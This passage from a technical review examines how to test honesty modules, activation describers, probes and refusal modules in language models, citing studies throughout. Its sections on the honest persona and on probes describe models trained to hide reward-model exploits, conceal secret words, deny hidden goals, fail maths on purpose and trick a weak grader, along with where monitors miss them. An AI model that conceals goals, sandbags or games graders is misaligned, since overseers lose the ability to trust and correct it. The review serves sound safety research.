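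All three designs rest on the claim that the module draws on information inside the model. The module might instead judge only the visible text, like the human simulator in the reporter problem. One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a count after each sentence, but the first, marked "(12)", has only 11 words. The model's confession was correct that the letter broke the rule, which is helpful, but anyone could find the error by counting the words in the text.

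### The text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is a system that gets the same text and question as the module, but no activations. If it scores as well as the module, the test can't show whether the module reads the model or only the text, because the activations may contain the same information as the text. The baseline should otherwise be as similar to the module as possible, with the same underlying model and similar training, or a difference in their scores may have some other cause.

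Some questions can never favour the module. A model's activations depend only on the text *x* and the weights. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that if the text settles a fact *A*, then

*I*(*A*; *z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *x*)

where *z* is a description of the activation *h*, and *I* is mutual information. The description can't carry more information about the fact than the text does. A reader of activations can have an advantage only on facts about the model, such as what it learned in training or why it gave an answer.

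Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied this baseline to tests already used to evaluate describers. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Scores are the share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained describer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
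| Untrained describer | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The describer might work by recovering the text from the activations and answering from it. To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 0.64. So the describer's score on these questions shows that the activations preserve the input, but not that the describer reads what the model knows.

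Even a label that researchers compute from activations may be predictable from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3 70B had to predict how strongly its own activations favoured a fact it knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is. The model chose the right label out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial embeddings of two words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 50% of the time.

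### Giving the two models different knowledge

A better test gives the describer and the target different knowledge and checks whose knowledge appears in the describer's answers. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the target model, but not the describer, on their biographies.

When people's attributes fitted the stereotypes their names suggested, the trained describer named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on them, that figure fell to 3%. The describer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. When the attributes were also made-up words, the describer scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

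The researchers also reversed the test by training the describer on the made-up facts and pairing it with a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful describer should have scored zero. This one averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, compared with 0.24 when both models had been trained on the facts. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses, because each attribute had few possible values, but guesses aren't based on the target either.

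Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of these results by testing a describer trained on more varied tasks. They built their own set of people with shuffled attributes and gave the target only the words "My name is" and a name. Accuracy was about 14% on three open models, up from about 5% without describer training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The describer had trained only on the original models, not on the copies that learned the biographies, so the improvement is good evidence that it read something from the activations. In another test, Gemma models had learned to hide a secret word. The describer recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Most of its answers were still wrong, and they looked like its correct answers because it had not learned to express uncertainty.

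Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that describers got worse when they trained on the model they would audit. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without saying it, and then trained describers on different copies.

| What the describer trained on | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
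| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still detect the word inside describers that failed to report it. The word had been present throughout their training, so they may have learned to ignore it. A describer's report of nothing unusual is therefore weak evidence that nothing unusual is present.

A description can also be informative about an activation and still mislead its reader. Denamganaï studied natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations. Suppose the first model swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the second swaps them back before rebuilding. A human reader would get every verdict backwards, but the rebuilt activation would be unchanged, so neither the loss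 nor any other score for that activation could rule out the swap.

Denamganaï's experiments found more evidence of missing information than of private codes. In one, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this influence from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little about its effect. One of Karvonen and colleagues' describers did no better, but it was asked only to "Describe this text," and a direct question about the hint might have worked.

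### The honest persona's results

Dietz and colleagues tested their adapter on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward model and never admit it. One bias favours answers that give a country's population in brackets. Someone who doesn't know about the bias has no reason to regard this as misbehaviour. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

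| Reviewer | Hidden misbehaviour detected | Clean answers cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter trained on the concealing model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| First adapter, earlier activations unaltered | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
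| Second adapter, earlier activations unaltered | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

None of the training data contained the planted biases. For the adapter trained on the concealing model's answers, the team also left out every topic close to reward hacking, partly because examples with unmentioned hacks could have taught the adapter not to mention hacks.

The last two rows matter most for the claim that the adapter reads the model's internals. In the two rows above them, the adapter is on while the model re-reads the whole conversation, so the adapter changes the activations it is supposed to report on. The last two variants switch the adapter on only after the answer, so it works from the activations the model originally produced. They still beat ordinary Llama on average, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 24, and one of them wrongly flagged 22% of clean answers.

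This drop doesn't show that the original activations lacked the information. Attention moves information from an earlier token to a later one according to the product of the later token's query *q* and the earlier token's key *k*. An adapter that is on throughout can change both:

(*q* + d*q*) · (*k* + d*k*) = *q* · *k* + d*q* · *k* + *q* · d*k* + d*q* · d*k*

If the adapter is active only after the answer, d*k* is zero and the last two terms disappear. The adapter then has fewer ways to bring existing information forward, and it can't process the answer a second time.

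Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the instruction. The difference between 84.8% and 87.3% could therefore be luck. The drop from leaving the earlier activations unaltered is more believable, because it was 9 to 11 points for both kinds of training data.

### What the persona's baseline leaves open

Unlike ordinary Llama, the adapter was trained on thousands of reviews, runs on weights that contain the planted biases, and has access to the concealing model's activations for the answer. Any of these advantages could explain the 50-point gap in detection.

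There is direct evidence that the second advantage is large. When the team switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked about hidden biases, it often listed specific habits, such as asking for tips in German and paying excessive compliments in Chinese. There was no answer to review, so this knowledge came from the weights. With such a list, an adapter could flag a German answer that asks for a tip, even if it used no information about how the model came to write that answer. This would still be useful to an auditor looking for trained habits, but it would be little help against a deception that the model devised for one conversation.

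Such lists need their own control, because models also confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, which has no planted objective, and it falsely confessed on four. A concealing model like the one in the persona experiments admitted to "a hidden objective" and to wanting to take over the world, but denied exploiting its reward model. A list that matches the planted biases one by one is therefore much better evidence than a vague admission, because such a match is hard to explain as chance.

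An easy control would be to give ordinary Llama the same review training and a written list of the biases. If it detected about 96% of the misbehaviour, the text and the list would be enough to explain the score, though the adapter might still work in another way.

Developers could settle the question by exchanging activations. They would keep the text, the adapter and the concealing model's weights the same during the review, but replace the stored activations for the conversation with those that ordinary Llama computes on the same text. If detection stayed near its original level, that would suggest the review depends on knowledge in the weights, whereas a fall towards 46% would suggest it depends on the state of the model that wrote the answer. The variants with unaltered activations suit this test because their reviews already start from stored activations. Detection could also fall because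 the mixture of two models is unnatural, so developers should check that the reviewer still catches ordinary faults, such as flattery, after the exchange.

Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two sources differently, by swapping system prompts between answers. For example, a prompt encouraging flattery might accompany an answer written without it. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma model trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained on Qwen's answers, where Gemma had no original intention to report. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. They call this estimate approximate, and it assumes that clues in the text were equally useful in both sets of answers.

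### Probes on cases the text cannot settle

The strongest evidence that internal reading is possible comes from *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study of probes by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript shows that the model had the correct information, as when it misreports a tool's result, and introspective if only facts about the model can determine whether the statement is false. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for contextual falsehoods, then tested the probes on introspective ones.

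The main test used eight adapters, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each gives Qwen3.6-27B a hidden goal, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and makes it deny having that goal. A model with a different goal gives the same denial truthfully, so a text-only reader can only guess which denial is false. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

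The probe might have recognised which adapter was on, since each adapter changes the activations in its own way. The researchers therefore also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender. But the two kinds of denial concern different topics, and a probe might react to any topic that featured in the adapter's training.

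The eighth model, which the researchers built themselves, addresses both objections. It steers users towards a fictional cloud provider if the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers, and behaves normally if the prompt marks them as free users. It denies having this goal in both cases. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the denials to free users. A probe that recognised the adapter or the topic would have flagged both. The prompt reveals the type of customer, but a reader could use this to identify the false denials only if they already knew the rule.

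Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. If so, an auditor who questioned it only as a free user would miss the goal.

The probe scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model that deliberately fails mathematics questions. The researchers argue that this model may not represent its goal until it has acted on it. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of a deliberate failure, but that example also put evidence of the goal in the transcript.

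Their test on politically sensitive questions provides less evidence about whether the probes read the model's internal state. All four types of probe detected false answers from Chinese models with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But a well-informed reader could have identified these falsehoods from the text, which is how the researchers labelled them.

A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe on the hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The information therefore reaches the model's output probabilities even when its written answer is a denial. This is encouraging for honesty modules, since a module would not have to extract it from deep inside the network, but it doesn't show that any particular confession or adapter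 uses the information.

### What self-report training teaches

If honesty training taught a model to consult its own state, we would expect the model's own mistakes to be the best training material. But in *Spilling the Beans*, half of the answers in the exchanges were false ones that Li, Phuong and Tan had chosen and supplied. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the method doesn't work without these false answers, but also makes the model less reliable. They compared supplied errors with GPT-4.1's own errors on the same questions.

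| | Supplied errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions the original model had answered correctly | 48% | 11% |
| Admissions after wrong answers minus admissions after right ones, under orders to conceal mistakes | 48 points | 5 points |

The original model was wrong on 9% of the factual questions when asked again, so training on its own errors did little harm. However, that training barely helped outside the training task. In another test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret aim, such as obtaining the user's email address. When asked directly, the version trained on supplied errors admitted the aim almost every time, while the version trained on its own errors did so much less reliably.

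Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for why training a model to disown its own mistakes doesn't teach honesty, and their results supported neither. One was that the model believes those mistakes, but training on mistakes it gave only 13% of the time on average transferred as badly as training on mistakes it gave 65% of the time. The other was that the model had learned only to reject its own answers, but both versions of the model rejected other people's wrong answers 89% of the time. The researchers' remaining guess is that training transfers when it teaches the model to report in line with what it already believes. They couldn't look for this inside GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, and the results come from one model and largely from one random seed.

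Training on self-reports could improve them in at least three ways. It may make the model more honest in general, create a separate channel in which the usual reasons to conceal don't apply, or just make reports more thorough. OpenAI's confessions fit the third explanation better than their name suggests. When a confession missed a violation, the cause was almost always confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. If few confessions were dishonest to begin with, most of the improvement must have come from more careful checking.

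OpenAI also gives an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, defined as the chance that the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. This rate depends on how often the model breaks its instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it didn't confess to 22% of its violations.

Another OpenAI experiment favours the idea of a separate channel. A weak grader scored both the model's answers and its confessions, and the model learned to trick the grader with its answers. False confessions could have tricked the grader too, but the rate of honest confessions rose to nearly 100%. OpenAI suggests that a true account is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader. That would explain the model's incentive to confess, but it could have found the faults by checking its answer as any reader would.

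If the channel matters, the same request should work less well when presented as an ordinary question from the user. The persona experiments partly test this, because some instructions were written in the voice of a new personality and others in the voice of a user investigating the model. For the adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers and left on throughout, the choice of instruction changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the special marker came before both kinds of instruction, so it may have been enough to open the channel.

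An honesty module used for auditing also has to reveal more than developers could learn from the training data. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports (2026)* examines models that were trained on narrow material, such as obvious lies, and then misbehaved more widely. It separates narrow reports, which repeat a training example ("I can say that moon is made of cheese"), from broad ones, which name the general habit ("I give false information"). Developers could get the narrow reports by reading the data and might guess the broad ones from it too, so a fair baseline would be another model that reads the training data and predicts how the trained model will behave.

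## Testing whether a refusal module responds to harm

A refusal module is supposed to respond to harm. Refusals are easy to observe, but a refusal alone doesn't show whether harm caused it. Training on refusals of harmful requests can teach the module to recognise harm, to produce refusal wording such as "I'm sorry", or to connect the two so that recognised harm leads to a refusal.

*SafeSwitch* (2025) separates three functions: predicting harm, triggering a refusal, and writing it. A probe predicts whether the reply will be unsafe and, if so, switches on an output head trained on written refusals. Developers can test the probe against labels, check when the switch turns on, and read the head's output. In most models, the same training examples shape all three functions, with no clear boundaries between them.

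Wording alone can make a model refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B, a model without assistant training, refused both safe and unsafe requests when researchers started its replies with an apology. One of the safe requests was about stopping a Python process.

### Why the refusal rate on harmful requests misleads

Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Developers add a module that multiplies the odds of refusal by 7.4 for every request, harmful or not. For harmful requests, the odds go from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the refusal rate rises to 88%. For harmless requests, the odds go from 1:19 to about 7.4:19, so the rate rises to 28%.

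The module raises the log odds of refusal by 2 for both harmful and harmless requests, so its selective effect is zero. It still looks like a success to developers who measure only harmful requests. Log odds also give a fairer comparison than refusal rates, because the gap between the rates for harmful and harmless requests grows from 45 percentage points to 60 even though the module doesn't respond to harm.

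If every training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a module can minimise the loss by refusing everything. Adding harmless examples helps only if they rule out the shortcuts that the harmful ones allow. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by removing the harm from training requests and keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it "legally and securely".

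Before safety training, a Llama 3 variant that rarely refused anything refused 4% of these harmless versions. It refused all of them after training only on harmful requests, and 71% when the training also included ordinary harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45%.

The model trained with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples refused at least 98% of harmful requests on standard benchmarks, but it also refused 96% of grade-school mathematics questions. Xue and colleagues then replaced the ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones built from the harmful training requests. With these, the model refused only 1% of mathematics questions and still refused 92–98% of harmful requests. But it also refused 59% of the requests on a benchmark of harmless requests designed to sound harmful, so the matched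 examples had not fully taught it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

These figures come from searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a reply that apologises and then helps would count as a refusal.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Researchers often look for a concept inside a model by averaging its activations over two groups of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. They then add the resulting direction to the activations on a new input, which is called steering, to see what the direction does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction that, when added, made models refuse harmless instructions.

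Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers can't show whether this direction represents harm or refusal, because the two groups differ in both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds.

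| Request | Activations at the end of the request | Activations at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

The activations at the end of the request therefore tended to reflect whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later tended to reflect whether the model would refuse. Harmless requests that models refuse often sound alarming, so the bottom row is also some evidence that the earlier activations encode more than alarming words.

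Zhao and colleagues then took a direction from each position. Steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers needed a test in which harm and refusal wording would lead to opposite answers, so they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

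The result for the harm direction is convincing, because a direction that only encouraged refusal wording should have made "Certainly" less likely. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. "No" is itself a refusal word, so steering towards refusal could keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement of harm had changed. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem. In the discussion below their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

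### Which components write the refusal

A direction doesn't show which parts of a network produce it. Each layer of a language model contains an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which, unlike attention, processes each token's activations separately. Both components add their output to the activations passing through the layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured what these outputs contribute in 18 pairs, each a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant.

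To measure harm information, they trained linear probes on the output of each component. To measure refusal, they converted the activations into scores for possible next tokens and calculated

*S* = log(total weight of refusal tokens) − log(total weight of compliance tokens)

A component's refusal writing is how much *S* changes when the component adds its output. The researchers averaged this over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless prompts. *S* works much like the logarithm of the odds of refusal, so the invented module, which raises those odds by the same factor on every prompt, would add 2 to *S* in both sets and score 2 − 2 = 0. As with probes, a positive score could also come from differences in topic or wording between the two sets.

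Probes detected harm better from attention than from MLPs in all 36 models. Assistant training didn't systematically improve detection from either, so most of the harm information was already there. However, the MLPs' selective effect on refusal words increased with training in all 18 pairs. Their effect on these words rose from 1.1 to 4.2 times their effect on matched sets of other words, so they were not just making all words more likely. The share of the MLPs' positive effect that came from the last quarter of the network also rose, from a median of 23% to 64%.

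Weng and colleagues tested the connection by running the model on a harmless prompt with attention outputs inserted from a matched harmful prompt. In another run, they also restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs. The table gives the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Model | Unchanged | Harmful attention outputs | Later MLP outputs restored |
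|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the models, information from attention caused refusals, and most of its effect passed through later MLPs. Restoring attention outputs in the same later layers had much less effect on the refusal score. In Gemma4-12B, restoring the selected MLPs removed 82% of the change in the refusal score, only slightly more than the 74% removed by restoring a random set of later MLPs. The exchange had no effect on refusals in Qwen3.5-9B and hardly any in the three models tested with reasoning switched on, so the route from attention to MLPs isn't established for every model.

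### A loss that targets both directions

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, developers might train the connection directly. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, do this with an adapter and a loss on the two directions. Let *p* be the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the request and the harm direction, and let *q* be the similarity between the activations at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The added losses are

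harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − *p*) + max(0, 0.5 − *q*)

harmless request: max(0, *p*) + max(0, *q*)

Harmful requests must activate both directions to at least 0.5, and harmless requests must activate neither. The loss includes similar terms for the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also includes ordinary training on written refusals and a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities on harmless requests.

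No term in the loss makes *q* depend on *p*, although the method's name stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling". If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, the loss is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if *p* were 0.9. A model could reach zero loss by computing the two separately from the same labels. However, the two directions became more alike in the trained layers, which suggests some coupling. A more direct test would be to steer along the harm direction before and after training and compare how much refusal it causes.

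Chua and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and added the parts of the loss one at a time. The harmfulness score in the table is a judge model's average rating of replies to adversarial versions of harmful requests, where 0 is the safest. They measured needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmfulness | Llama: needless refusals | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmfulness | Qwen: needless refusals |
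|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusals and penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Refusals, penalty and direction losses | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Comparing only ordinary fine-tuning with the full method would overstate the effect of the direction losses. Most of the fall in needless refusals came with the penalty, which doesn't involve harm or refusal directions. Adding the direction losses then roughly halved the harmfulness score and reduced needless refusals a little further. The refusal examples stayed the same, so they can't explain that improvement.

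It still isn't clear that coupling explains the result. The researchers calculated the initial directions from 300 additional harmful prompts, which gave the full method a little more information. They also didn't test a version with only the refusal term, *q*, or one with arbitrary directions. If the refusal term alone worked as well, the harm direction would be unnecessary.

The low rate of needless refusals also didn't carry over to larger models. With the full method, it rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.4% to 3.5% for Qwen 2.5 72B. On a second benchmark, the rate for Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

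### Testing both sides of the boundary

Developers can use pairs of matched prompts to test a refusal module's behaviour without looking inside it. The two prompts in a pair share a topic and as much wording as possible, but only one asks for something harmful. Answering the harmful prompt is a missed refusal, and refusing the harmless one is a needless refusal. In a hypothetical example, developers test two modules on 200 pairs and on 200 harmless prompts about unrelated topics such as cooking.

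| Prompts refused | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless, unrelated topic | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Harmless, matched | 10 of 200 | 170 of 200 |

Both modules refuse 90% of harmful prompts and almost never refuse a question about cooking, so a developer who checked only those rates would approve both. But module A refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one in at least 170 pairs, while module B does so in at most 30, because it refuses the harmless prompt in all the others. Module A responds mainly to harm, and module B mainly to the topic or wording.

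The harmless prompts must be hard enough to show whether the module responds to harm or just to sensitive words. *The Safety Operator* (2026) warns against using openly protective requests, such as asking how to prevent a crime, because models almost never refuse them. It instead pairs harmful requests with harmless educational, ambiguous or fictional ones that share sensitive words with them, and models refused about 18–20% of these harmless requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that some refusals of harmful prompts also depended on particular words, though this was less common in larger models on its main test set.

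In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a political persuasion policy, using 1,539 held-out prompt pairs. The policy required the model to answer factual questions but refuse requests for manipulation or propaganda. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the other is a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Many people would call the second request ordinary political speech, so the test measures whether the model follows this policy rather than whether it recognises harm in general.

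Testing a refusal module only on harmful requests can be misleading. In one study, after a model was trained only on refusals of political requests, its rate of unsafe replies on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its rate of needless refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the model with and without about 5,000 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones.

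| Held-out prompts refused | Without harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless side | 32.94% | 4.16% |

That is about 443 fewer needless refusals and 64 more missed ones. A general reluctance to refuse would probably have caused more missed refusals. If training had cut the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt, by enough to explain the drop on harmless prompts, the refusal rate on harmful prompts would have fallen to about 50%. This estimate is rough because it treats all prompts within each group as alike, but it suggests that the model became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

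The improvement was limited to the political pairs. In another comparison, verified harmless counterparts reduced needless refusals on these pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. In a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, needless refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the pairs but rose slightly on XSTest.

Even on the political pairs, a model may be able to do well by answering questions and refusing instructions to write, which is an easier rule than the intended one. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something. The same generator produced the training pairs, so they may share this pattern. Testing the model on harmless writing tasks and harmful questions on the same topics would show whether it had learned the easier rule.

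## Validating the tests and deciding how much evidence is enough

Any of these tests can give a wrong result. A probe can find information in layers that have learned nothing, and matched prompts can share a pattern nobody noticed. Developers can measure how often a test is wrong by running it on modules whose roles they already know.

A positive control is a model in which the role is certainly present because someone built it in. If a test can't detect the role there, failing to detect it elsewhere is weak evidence that it's absent. A negative control is a module with the same name and size as the real one but no targeted training, such as an adapter trained only on ordinary text. If an honesty adapter and its negative control both score 85%, the honesty training can't be the reason for the score. The adapters trained without routing in the reward-hacking experiments were a similar control.

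*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used both kinds of control to check a test of whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them was noise. He then trained models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful from none to all, to see how small a change the test could detect. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points, so when it finds no change, a larger shift is unlikely.

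### Networks with planted roles

A positive control for tests that look inside a network has to be a network whose internal workings are known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", one layer marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1, and the next averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each variable has its own directions in the activations, so researchers know what a correct analysis should find.

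Unlike trained networks, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and variables that don't overlap. To make one more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compressed version of a sorting network, with a loss that rewarded matching the original layer by layer. It sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single quantity, where the original had a separate activation for every position. The original program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

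In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used interchange interventions to train 86 small networks to follow known programs. The original form of this training exchanges only the parts with an assigned role, and the team found that other parts could still affect the output. They added a loss that penalises any change in the output when an unassigned part is exchanged.

They then used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding which connections a network uses for its task. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and checks the effect, did better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts it can mask. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference.

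The result may partly reflect how the team built the networks. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because the team trained them until they made no errors on the validation data, and this could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Setting unassigned parts to zero also changed the output, although replacing them with their average values did not. This could mean that the planted roles are not entirely accurate, or that setting activations to zero is an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe.

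### Error rates on language models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules in 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model. Each copy made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies had also learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or by citing irrelevant facts. A second model saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

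| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradient methods, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision, were the only kind of internal tool that clearly helped. They identified the facts the rule used with an AUROC above 0.79. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label, did no better than chance (about 0.50). When the models' explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. A developer who tested a tool only on such models, without comparing it with asking the model, could credit the tool with information that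 a simple question would have provided.

Activation describers also make many errors on planted secrets. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four describers on models that hide a secret word. The describers named the word correctly between 17% and 65% of the time. Their stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, and one describer reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times was more informative, because the right answer came back in 75% of the attempts and the wrong one in 10%.

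Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Describers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers trained models from a different family on these models' answers, the describers' success rate fell to 16.3%, although the new models showed the quirk about as often as the originals.

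One possible reason is that quirks are easier to find when they come from training on unnatural text, which leaves traces in the activations. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers may not have those traces. Since real cases are probably harder than planted ones, a tool's failure on a planted behaviour is more informative than its success.

### What counts as one test

Suppose developers test a lie detector on 3,000 answers, 500 from each of six kinds of lie absent from training. This measures its accuracy on those six kinds precisely. But its accuracy on a seventh kind depends on how much kinds of lie differ, and the developers have only six kinds from which to estimate that. If the detector were no better than a text-only baseline and had an independent 50% chance of beating it on each kind, it would still beat the baseline on all six kinds 1.6% of the time and on at least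 five 11% of the time.

The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey statistics, shows how much information related examples share:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of examples per group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 500 answers per kind and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is about 101, so the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 30 independent ones. More answers from the same six kinds would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 6/0.2 = 30.

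The difference is large in real data too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of a model's score on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled it, from 0.44 points to 1.34. Kaplan's test has 180 prompts, made from 30 questions in six wordings each, but he counts them as 30 units.

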